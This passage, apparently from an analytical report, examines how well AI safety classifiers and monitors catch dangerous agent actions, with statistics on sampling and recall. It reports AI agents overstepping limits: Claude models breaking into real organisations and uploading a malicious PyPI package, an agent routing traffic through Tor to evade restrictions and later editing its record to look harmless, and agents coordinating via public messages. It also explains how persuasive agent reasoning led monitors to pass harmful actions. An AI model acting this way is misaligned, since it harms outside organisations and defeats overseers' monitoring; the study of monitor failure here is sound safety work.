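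The classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic calls this 17% miss rate "the honest number". With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

That interval allows only for chance. A bigger problem is that Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which is a form of verification bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice half of all overeager actions, and that the classifier misses 17% of those and 40% of the rest. Its true miss rate is then 28.5%, but a test set built this way would give 17%.

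Anthropic also tuned stage 1 on the 52 actions and used them to compare different inputs for the classifier. A classifier usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so this too may make the 17% figure optimistic.

The results by stage suggest where the misses are. Stage 1 missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, and stage 2 released another 10.4% that stage 1 had flagged. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) On the 10,000 ordinary calls, stage 1 flagged about 850 and stage 2 released about 810 of them. If the 52 actions were typical, the calls released by stage 2 would contain about 60% of the misses, though they make up only about 8% of the calls the classifier allowed. A reviewer would then find threats among them about 18 times as often as among the calls that passed stage 1. Fifty-two cases are too few to establish that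 ratio, and people may be more likely to notice the kinds of threat that stage 1 also flags. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

The confidence interval for the synthetic exfiltration attempts is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, because there were 1,000 attempts. But the interval applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated.

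Anthropic calls auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every request. The documentation warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

### One dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

By August 2026 Anthropic was making auto mode the default on several plans, and it compared the classifier with people who approve actions by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. A known threat placed among ordinary items in this way is called a seeded positive. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

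The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
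| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused (4%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). If Anthropic had built a test set only from the refused commands, it would have measured a miss rate of 4% instead of 11% overall. The same kind of selection shaped the 52 overeager actions. The difference between 4% and 12% is unlikely to be chance if the commands were all different. But Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands the study used, and a few commands repeated many times could produce such a gap by themselves.

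Human reviewers may also miss the threats that a spot check looks for. In the table, testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A spot-check reviewer reads more closely than someone trying to finish a coding task, but could tire in the same way over 2,000 mostly harmless actions.

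The study's advantage as a measure of misses is that the threats it counted did not depend on what the testers paid attention to. Its weakness is that the commands were written to be clearly dangerous. Auto mode let through 11% of them, a figure the programmer Simon Willison also pointed out. That is a miss rate on obvious threats, and the rate could be higher on subtle ones.

### Injected attacks and flagged sessions

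Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

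Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on the unseen attacks shows that the classifier improved against the kinds of attack Apollo writes. The gain on the other attacks is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to them. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could still be higher than 7%, because a deliberately malicious action can be easier to recognise than an honest mistake. Anthropic's classifier missed a larger share of the overeager actions than of the synthetic exfiltration attempts.

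Anthropic also commissioned an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, to hide hostile instructions in material that agents read. The tester ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, there was almost nothing for the classifier to catch.

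Only one of Anthropic's tests looked for serious harm in ordinary auto mode sessions. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. It found harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand.

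These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what proportion of manual or auto mode sessions its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. There would then be 6.3 known harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 7.2 in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If the flagging rates were equal, auto mode would look much better, as Anthropic concludes. People may also choose auto mode for different work. Nobody read the unflagged sessions, so neither figure includes harmful actions that both the classifier and the safety systems missed.

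Anthropic claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The study of 1,053 testers supports this well, but people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is an easy rate to beat. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's synthetic threats

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic data because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous situations they wanted to test. The snapshot had seven denials per 10,000 actions. At that rate, collecting 1,000 real threats from the denials would take more than 1.4 million actions, even if every denial were correct, and the collection would include none of the threats the classifier missed.

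Auto-review's recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% on attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read. The higher figure covers three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

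Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench. That test counted a transcript as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching each dangerous action. OpenAI doesn't give the size of any of these sets, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

The Trajectory Labs test was less favourable. According to Anthropic, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 of 720 attempts) when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) under Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. This reduction doesn't measure recall, because some harmful actions may never have gone to the reviewer. A competitor also paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published it. Still, a 70% reduction in one test and 99.3% recall in another show how much the results depend on who writes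 the attacks.

OpenAI did test Auto-review on real requests, but only to measure how often it would disrupt users' work. It approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in internal sessions. This measure treats the user's approval as correct. If OpenAI's staff approve dangerous requests even a fraction as often as the 1,053 testers did, Auto-review and the user were both wrong in some of the cases where they agreed.

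Trębacz and colleagues state that users should not rely on Auto-review to guarantee security. People and automated attackers found ways to mislead it during testing, and OpenAI was still fixing these weaknesses when it published the results. The company also says that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, where a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do, because such a model might write a request that looks harmless.

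### AmPermBench

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found far more misses. It tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stored files. Each request has a clear aim, but many leave the target or scope vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with several similarly named jobs. Each request has a fixed list of the targets the user has authorised, and an action on any other target counts as unsafe.

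The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with the list. A human annotator checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Share of unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70% |
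| File edits that skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 81% runs from 74% to 87% and accounts for some actions coming from the same request. Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode.

The unscored file edits account for part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. The simulated systems kept their records in project files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files directly. Auto mode allows such edits without checking them. How much this matters in practice depends on how often project files control live systems. Ji and colleagues give configuration management, infrastructure code and data pipelines as examples.

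Without the file edits, the miss rate is still 70%, so most of the gap comes from the tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The classifier doesn't receive the tool output that might show which is which. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block was practically no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. The agent retried some blocked restarts one by one, which inflates the count of safe actions blocked. In high-stakes settings, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

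Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. That seems right. They tested one agent model on four kinds of task, with one run per request, using auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and more rules. But their result does show that the classifier's miss rate isn't fixed at 17%. A company whose users often give vague instructions for work near other people's files could have a much higher rate, which Anthropic's tests would not reveal.

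### What a sample of allowed actions would add

AmPermBench is the only one of these tests that has a safety judgement for every action that went through, whether or not the classifier scored it. Of the 111 actions that the classifier scored and allowed, 64 were unsafe, a pool miss rate of 58%. That rate isn't useful outside the benchmark, because more than half of all the benchmark's actions were unsafe. The share of unsafe actions in ordinary traffic is surely far smaller, but none of the companies' tests measured it.

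Cursor, which makes a coding tool with its own classifier, has labelled ordinary traffic. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the company took about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, removed repeats of common actions and labelled the remaining 6,122 actions. The paper doesn't give a pool miss rate, and removing repeats means the set no longer reflects how often each action occurs. Like OpenAI, Cursor also added generated cases because the worst actions are too rare in normal use.

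Rarity is a good reason to use synthetic threats, but only a random sample of real approvals can limit how many threats the classifier could have missed among them. Scaled up to a million actions, OpenAI's snapshot has 71,300 approvals, 700 denials and 928,000 actions inside the sandbox. If perfect reviewers read 2,000 randomly drawn approvals and found no threats, the approvals would contain at most about 105 misses, at 95% confidence. If 100 of the 700 denials were real threats, Auto-review's recall on the requests it judged would then be at least 49%. In the running example of 990,000 allowed actions, a clean sample of 2,000 and the same 100 catches gave a lower bound of only 6%. Auto-review's bound is higher because the sandbox keeps most harmless actions away from the reviewer, which leaves far fewer approvals to sample from.

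The sample would also test whether the synthetic results hold for real work. If all 700 denials were correct and Auto-review caught real threats at the same 90.3% rate as synthetic overeager ones, the approvals would contain about 75 misses. A sample of 2,000 would then have an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 100 denials were correct, there would be about 11 misses and the chance would be 26%. OpenAI would therefore also have to review the denials to interpret a sample with no misses. Any miss it found would be a useful example of a threat that nobody had noticed or thought to write into a synthetic test.

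None of this covers the 928,000 actions inside the sandbox. If a separate sample of 2,000 of those contained no threats, there could still be up to about 1,390 threats among them, 13 times as many as could be among the approvals. The sandbox limits the damage most of them could do, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could take actions there that Auto-review never checks.

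## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for incidents a first scan had missed

In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This wider search makes it unlikely that there were many more incidents of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about incidents that look innocent in the transcript.

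### The first scan

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day Anthropic had found all three incidents, spread over six runs.

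In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

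Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 2,000 of these transcripts would have had an 8% chance of including any of the six. For events this rare, a full search is better than a random sample, provided it does cover every transcript.

Anthropic (2026) explained in September that it had relied on an agentic search, in which a model decides what to look up, in order to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering transcripts for METR. A scan of those transcripts found a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, about three months before the other three incidents.

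No check confined to the 141,006 transcripts could have revealed the gap in coverage. Even a perfect reading of them all would have found six harmful runs and given an apparent recall of 100%. To test coverage, a team needs a second list of runs from a source the scan did not use, such as records of computing costs. It can then draw runs from that list at random and check whether each one was in the scan. If it draws 300 and finds them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of runs missing from the scan. METR did something similar in its OpenAI investigation when it traced randomly drawn messages back to the transcripts it had received.

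Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked about coverage before the fourth incident became public. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his earlier questions about which periods, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the test environments' network logs, which could have supplied the second list.

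METR may be able to check the search's coverage independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and METR does not appear to have published any findings by early October 2026.

Before July, Anthropic's monitoring largely skipped tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed the rest afterwards by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts. It doesn't give the sampling rate. A 10% sample would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven harmful runs now known, and a 1% sample would have had a 7% chance. The automated review would also have had to identify the sampled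 run as harmful.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) disputes Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misaligned models. He points out that the company did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is a strong objection to any claim that monitoring catches rare incidents, but a weaker one to the claim that it would catch a model that misbehaved everywhere, because only seven runs were involved.

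### What the filter left unread

Anthropic made the second search deliberately broad. It included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs, and logs of subagents that other agents had started. A first-stage filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review.

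The second stage therefore never read the low-scoring pool of this search, about 472 million transcripts. If a random sample of 2,000 contained no harmful transcripts, the upper bound on the harmful share would be 0.15%, the same as for the 990,000 agent actions, but 0.15% of this pool is about 706,000 transcripts. If the pool held seven harmful transcripts, a sample of 2,000 would include at least one of them about 3 times in 100,000. The team would have to read 44 million transcripts for an even chance of drawing one.

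The case for the filter has to rest on how it works, which gives a good reason to expect few misses, far better than any feasible sample could provide. A model that breaks into an outside system over the internet normally has to name that system in a command, so the name or address appears in the transcript. This reasoning would fail if a script assembled the address without it appearing in the transcript, or if the stored transcript was incomplete. The filter also wasn't designed to find harm that needs no internet connection, such as damage to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic could measure the filter's recall by running it on transcripts from runs that reached the internet according to network logs.

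The result covers only incidents of "similar or worse severity", and less severe ones did occur. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations in their sandboxes, though none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

It also does not cover tests that other organisations run. In late July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic says its own account leaves out that incident.

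### How much the four recovered incidents prove

The second search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence of good recall. These incidents served much like seeded positives, but with only four, recall could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Counting the seven harmful runs separately would raise that lower bound to 65%, but four of those runs were largely similar attacks on the same company.

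The search found no new incidents, which is also evidence. If there were five unknown incidents and the search finds half of all incidents, it would miss all five only 3% of the time. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against even five more incidents in the transcripts it covered, whereas a sample of 2,000 transcripts with no incidents could not have ruled out hundreds of thousands.

This reasoning assumes that the unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones. That is doubtful, because earlier transcript scans found all four known incidents, so they are the kind such a scan can find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search detects 95% of incidents like the known four and 5% of a less obvious kind. It would then have an 81% chance of finding all four known incidents. If there were also twenty incidents of the less obvious kind, it would have a 36% chance of missing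 all of them.

### Replaying the incidents through existing monitors

One of the known incidents would probably have escaped a monitor Anthropic already used. Anthropic ran the first three incidents through several of its safeguards to see which would have caught them. Its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second-stage filter. The monitor normally sees the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes between actions, but Anthropic also tested it without that text.

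| Incident | Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | Offline monitor, without it | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | No figure given | Would have blocked 55% |
| Research model | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing | Would have blocked 7% |

Throughout its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. Flagging one per cent of the run's roughly 1,880 actions still means about 19 flags, but Anthropic judges that the monitor would probably not have flagged the incident.

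The tool outputs in the transcript pointed to a real system much more clearly than the model's reasoning did. Anthropic showed the output of each tool call from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Since the model and the outputs were the same, the difference must have come from the surrounding text.

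Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the research model's transcript. The monitor had flagged this incident because the model eventually noted in its reasoning that it had harmed a real organisation. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, possibly because the actions and their results alone did not make the harm apparent. A monitor that never saw any agent's reasoning would therefore have caught the Mythos 5 incident but missed this one.

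Auto mode's classifier did well on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 without ever receiving the agent's reasoning, so something other than the missing reasoning may explain its poor result on the research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier has instructions not to block.

Two other safeguards did better, but their results are less informative. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They flag hacking in general, including legitimate exercises, so Anthropic does not use them in these tests. The company's new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them in response to these incidents, so they are still unproven on cases their designers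 had not seen.

### When the reviewer repeats the classifier's mistake

A spot check can fail the same way the offline monitor did. If the agent's explanation leads a classifier to score an action as safe, the action goes into the low-scoring pool. A reviewer who later draws that action and reads the same explanation may well believe it too.

People can also be misled by what a model writes about its surroundings. In its July account, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the package registry was part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. In one experiment, researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the internet connection look more real.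 At the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI upload, the edit raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%, so what the model wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions and no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading. A spot check therefore has to allow for persuasive but misleading text even when nobody suspects the agent of scheming.

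A reviewer's measured sensitivity can be almost irrelevant if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the classifier. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 threats are plain and the other 100 come with a persuasive explanation. The classifier and the reviewer each recognise 99% of the plain threats and 10% of the persuasive ones.

| | Plain | Persuasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
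| Flagged by the classifier | 891 | 10 | 901 |
| Missed by the classifier | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| Misses that the reviewer would recognise | about 9 | 9 | about 18 |

The reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% when tested on all 1,000 threats. But nearly all the threats in the low-scoring pool are persuasive ones, and the reviewer would recognise only about 18 of the 99 misses there, a sensitivity of 18%. If the reviewer found no threats in a sample of 2,000 actions from the pool, a team that corrected for 90% sensitivity would report an upper bound of 0.17% on the pool miss rate. The correct bound would be 0.83%, which allows about 8,200 misses in the pool of 990,000 actions instead of 1,650.

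Reviewer sensitivity should therefore be measured on threats that the classifier missed, although these are the hardest to collect. The reviewer also needs some evidence that did not lead the classifier to flag the action. In the replays, neither version of the offline monitor would have caught both the Mythos 5 and the research model incidents, but a team that ran both versions and followed up every flag would have caught them. Running both also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to judge correctly. Anthropic found that human reviewers of its training environments had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been.

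### The contractor traffic that no classifier read

The contractor case involved a classifier that never ran, rather than one that scored exchanges wrongly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

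A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging used for later review. The classifier had not scored any of this traffic, so monthly spot checks of low-scoring traffic could have kept finding no problems while the gap remained. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026.

Anthropic could search the raw transcripts again because they still existed. According to The Next Web, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts drawn at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible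 harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading all 62 was the right choice, since those transcripts had no obvious innocent explanation. The sample of 30 is less reassuring, because even if none of the 30 showed misuse, up to 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could have, at 95% confidence. Red-teaming is also where a malicious contractor would be hardest to spot, because asking for dangerous information is part of the job. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

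Staff read 92 transcripts, all flagged by Sonnet 5. The Next Web doesn't mention any sample of the rest, and even if a sample of 2,000 exchanges had contained nothing harmful, there could still have been about 199,000 harmful exchanges. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That argument is based on what it would take to get useful help with a weapon, which is probably more informative here than a sample. The company also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind had become more likely, which seems right because the setting had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

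### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had a much easier task because it knew exactly which runs to examine, and there were only 122. In a hacking exercise, it had deliberately given seven models internet access, with the developers' hacking classifiers switched off. It then reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts. It does not say whether a person read every transcript in full.

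The review found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Because AISI reviewed every run, these counts have no sampling error. They could still be too low if the scanners and the experts overlooked something, and the report does not measure how likely that is.

Ten of the 122 runs (8%) were affected, so a random sample of 30 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. In Anthropic's first scan, one run in 23,500 was harmful, so a random sample of 2,000 had an 8% chance of including at least one harmful run.

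The ten runs were not ten independent failures, however. AISI reports that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. The rate was 8% in these 122 runs, but it might be much lower in a new set without those messages.

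AISI's first warning came from its security team rather than from a transcript. On July 28 the team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

Traffic records have an advantage over transcripts because they don't depend on the agent's own account. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its malicious code. Such edits could mislead a person or model reading the agent's words, but they would not have removed the Tor connection from the traffic records. General security monitoring picked up that connection only after the agent had acted, and AISI is now adding monitors that watch each test as it runs. It is also auditing its past evaluations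 for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

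## Estimating missed violations in content moderation

Social media platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. Few posts break the rules, and the violations an automated system misses stay up among millions of acceptable posts. Researchers have worked out how many of the posts left up a platform must label to measure its recall, and how to reduce that number. European Union law now requires large platforms to publish their recall, but several of the first published figures probably don't come from a random sample of posts.

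### How many labels an estimate takes

Wei and colleagues point out that a platform can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of the posts it removed. If about 90% of removals are correct, fewer than 900 labels are enough to estimate precision to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Individual posts can still be hard to judge, and some need a lawyer or even a court ruling. To estimate recall, the platform must also label posts it left up, few of which are violations.

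Suppose people label n posts drawn at random from that pool. If the pool miss rate is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, or coefficient of variation (CV), and solving for n gives the sample size:

CV = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

If one post in 1,000 is a violation, a relative error of 10% requires n = 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 0.01), or about 100,000 labels. The estimate then falls within about 20% of the true rate 95% of the time. Wei and colleagues calculate that a margin of exactly 20% requires 95,941 labels, and 10% requires 383,762.

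The sample has to contain about 1/CV² misses, which is 100 here, however rare they are. The rarer they are, the more items people must read to find those 100. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) note in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* that at one positive in 10,000, random sampling takes 10,000 labels on average to find a single one. Finding 100 would take a million, more than all 990,000 low-scoring actions in the running example. Allowing for the size of the pool lowers the number of labels needed for the same precision to about 500,000. A sample of 2,000 is much too small. If 1 in 1,000 low-scoring actions were a threat, it would contain about two misses, and the relative error would be 71%.

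Comments are at least quick to label. Wei and colleagues' annotator labeled about 600 an hour, so 96,000 comments would take 160 hours. Reviewing 96,000 agent actions at two minutes each would take one person nearly two years.

The relative error in recall is roughly the relative error in the pool miss rate multiplied by one minus recall. For the keyword filter that caught 33% of toxic comments, a 20% margin on the pool miss rate puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. At a recall of 90%, the same margin would move recall by only about two points. This helps less than it seems to, because a good classifier leaves few misses to find, only 11 in the running example, which makes the pool miss rate harder to estimate.

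### Stratified sampling and the inverse-probability estimator

Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels they need. A second classifier scores every post that the platform left up, and the researchers sort the posts by score into bins of equal size. They draw a random sample from each bin, and a person labels every post drawn. The researchers then multiply each bin's miss rate by its share of all the posts left up and add up the results.

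Take a small pool of 1,000 posts, with invented numbers. The scoring model rates 100 of them high and 900 low, and the team samples the first group more heavily:

| Bin | Posts | Reviewed | Violations found | Each one counts as | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 100 | 50 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Low scores | 900 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The weights work as they do in the correction for verification bias. A violation counts as two where the team reviewed half of the posts, and as ten where it reviewed a tenth. This gives an estimate of 22 violations, or 2.2% of the pool. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5%, from seven violations in 140 reviews.

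Statisticians call this the inverse-probability estimator. If π is the chance that an item enters the sample, then

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over all the misses found

A miss with a one in ten chance of selection adds ten to the estimate when it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it counts once. The formula also works without bins, when every item has its own probability of selection, π. It requires only that the team knows π for each miss it finds and that no item has a π of zero. A team that never reads actions scoring below 0.1 cannot use the formula to estimate the misses among them.

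The team then divides its reviews among the bins. The estimate is most precise when each bin's share of the reviews is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. When misses are rare, that standard deviation is close to the square root of the bin's miss rate. A bin with 100 times the miss rate of another should therefore have only about ten times the sampling rate.

On the toxic comments, random sampling needed 2,247 labels to estimate the pool's 4.1% miss rate to within 20%. Eight bins based on RoBERTa, a language model that Wei and colleagues had trained to recognise toxicity, reduced the number to about 940. Bins based on a much simpler model that used single words reduced it to about 1,240. On six Reddit forums, the calculated reduction in labels ranged from 15% to 42%, although the scoring model was trained on a different forum.

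The recall estimates for those forums look more precise than they should. For r/legaladvice, a forum for legal questions, the paper gives a recall of 84% on personal attacks, with a 95% interval from 81% to 86%. This estimate is based on 400 labelled comments, of which six (1.5%) were attacks. By the paper's calculation, estimating such a low rate to within 20% would take about 5,000 labels. The 400 labels are compatible with a rate from about 0.6% to 2.4%, and so with a recall from about 76% to 93%. The 84% is also an upper limit, because the study had to count every removed comment as a personal attack, while moderators there remove many for being off topic.

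### When the scores hide confident misses

A poor scoring model doesn't bias the estimate, because a person makes the final judgement on each item, but it can make the estimate very noisy. Scores make good weights if items with higher scores are more likely to be misses. This was true of the toxic comments, because the filter under test checked for only ten keywords and the scores came from a much stronger model that could detect toxic comments containing none of them.

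A team that takes its weights from the classifier it is testing has no such second opinion. Weighting by score still helps reviewers find misses near the threshold, but the threats that the classifier most confidently scored as safe are the least likely to be selected. Suppose the average score in the pool of 990,000 actions is 0.05, and the team draws 2,000 actions with probability proportional to score. An action that scores 0.05 then has a 1 in 495 chance of selection, and one that scores 0.001 has a 1 in 24,750 chance. If 100 threats score 0.001, the sample will include none of them 99.6% of the time, and the estimate will leave them out. In nearly all the remaining cases it will include one, which will count as 24,750 misses. The estimates for these threats would average the correct 100 over many samples, but the team draws only one sample.

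Mussmann and colleagues studied models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and estimated the number of false alarms among 8.5 billion pairs. They expected most of them among 12.8 million pairs with similar wording, so they counted errors there separately, but they also drew a random sample from the remaining pairs and weighted it to represent them all. The models confidently matched even unrelated questions, such as one about the year 10,000 and one about new Indian banknotes. These errors were false alarms, not misses, but a check restricted to the similar pairs would have overlooked them.

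### Three bands in the running example

A team with 2,000 reviews might divide its pool of 990,000 low-scoring actions into three bands and concentrate on the highest scores:

| Band | Actions | Reviews | Share reviewed | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 600 | 1 in 133 | 133 |
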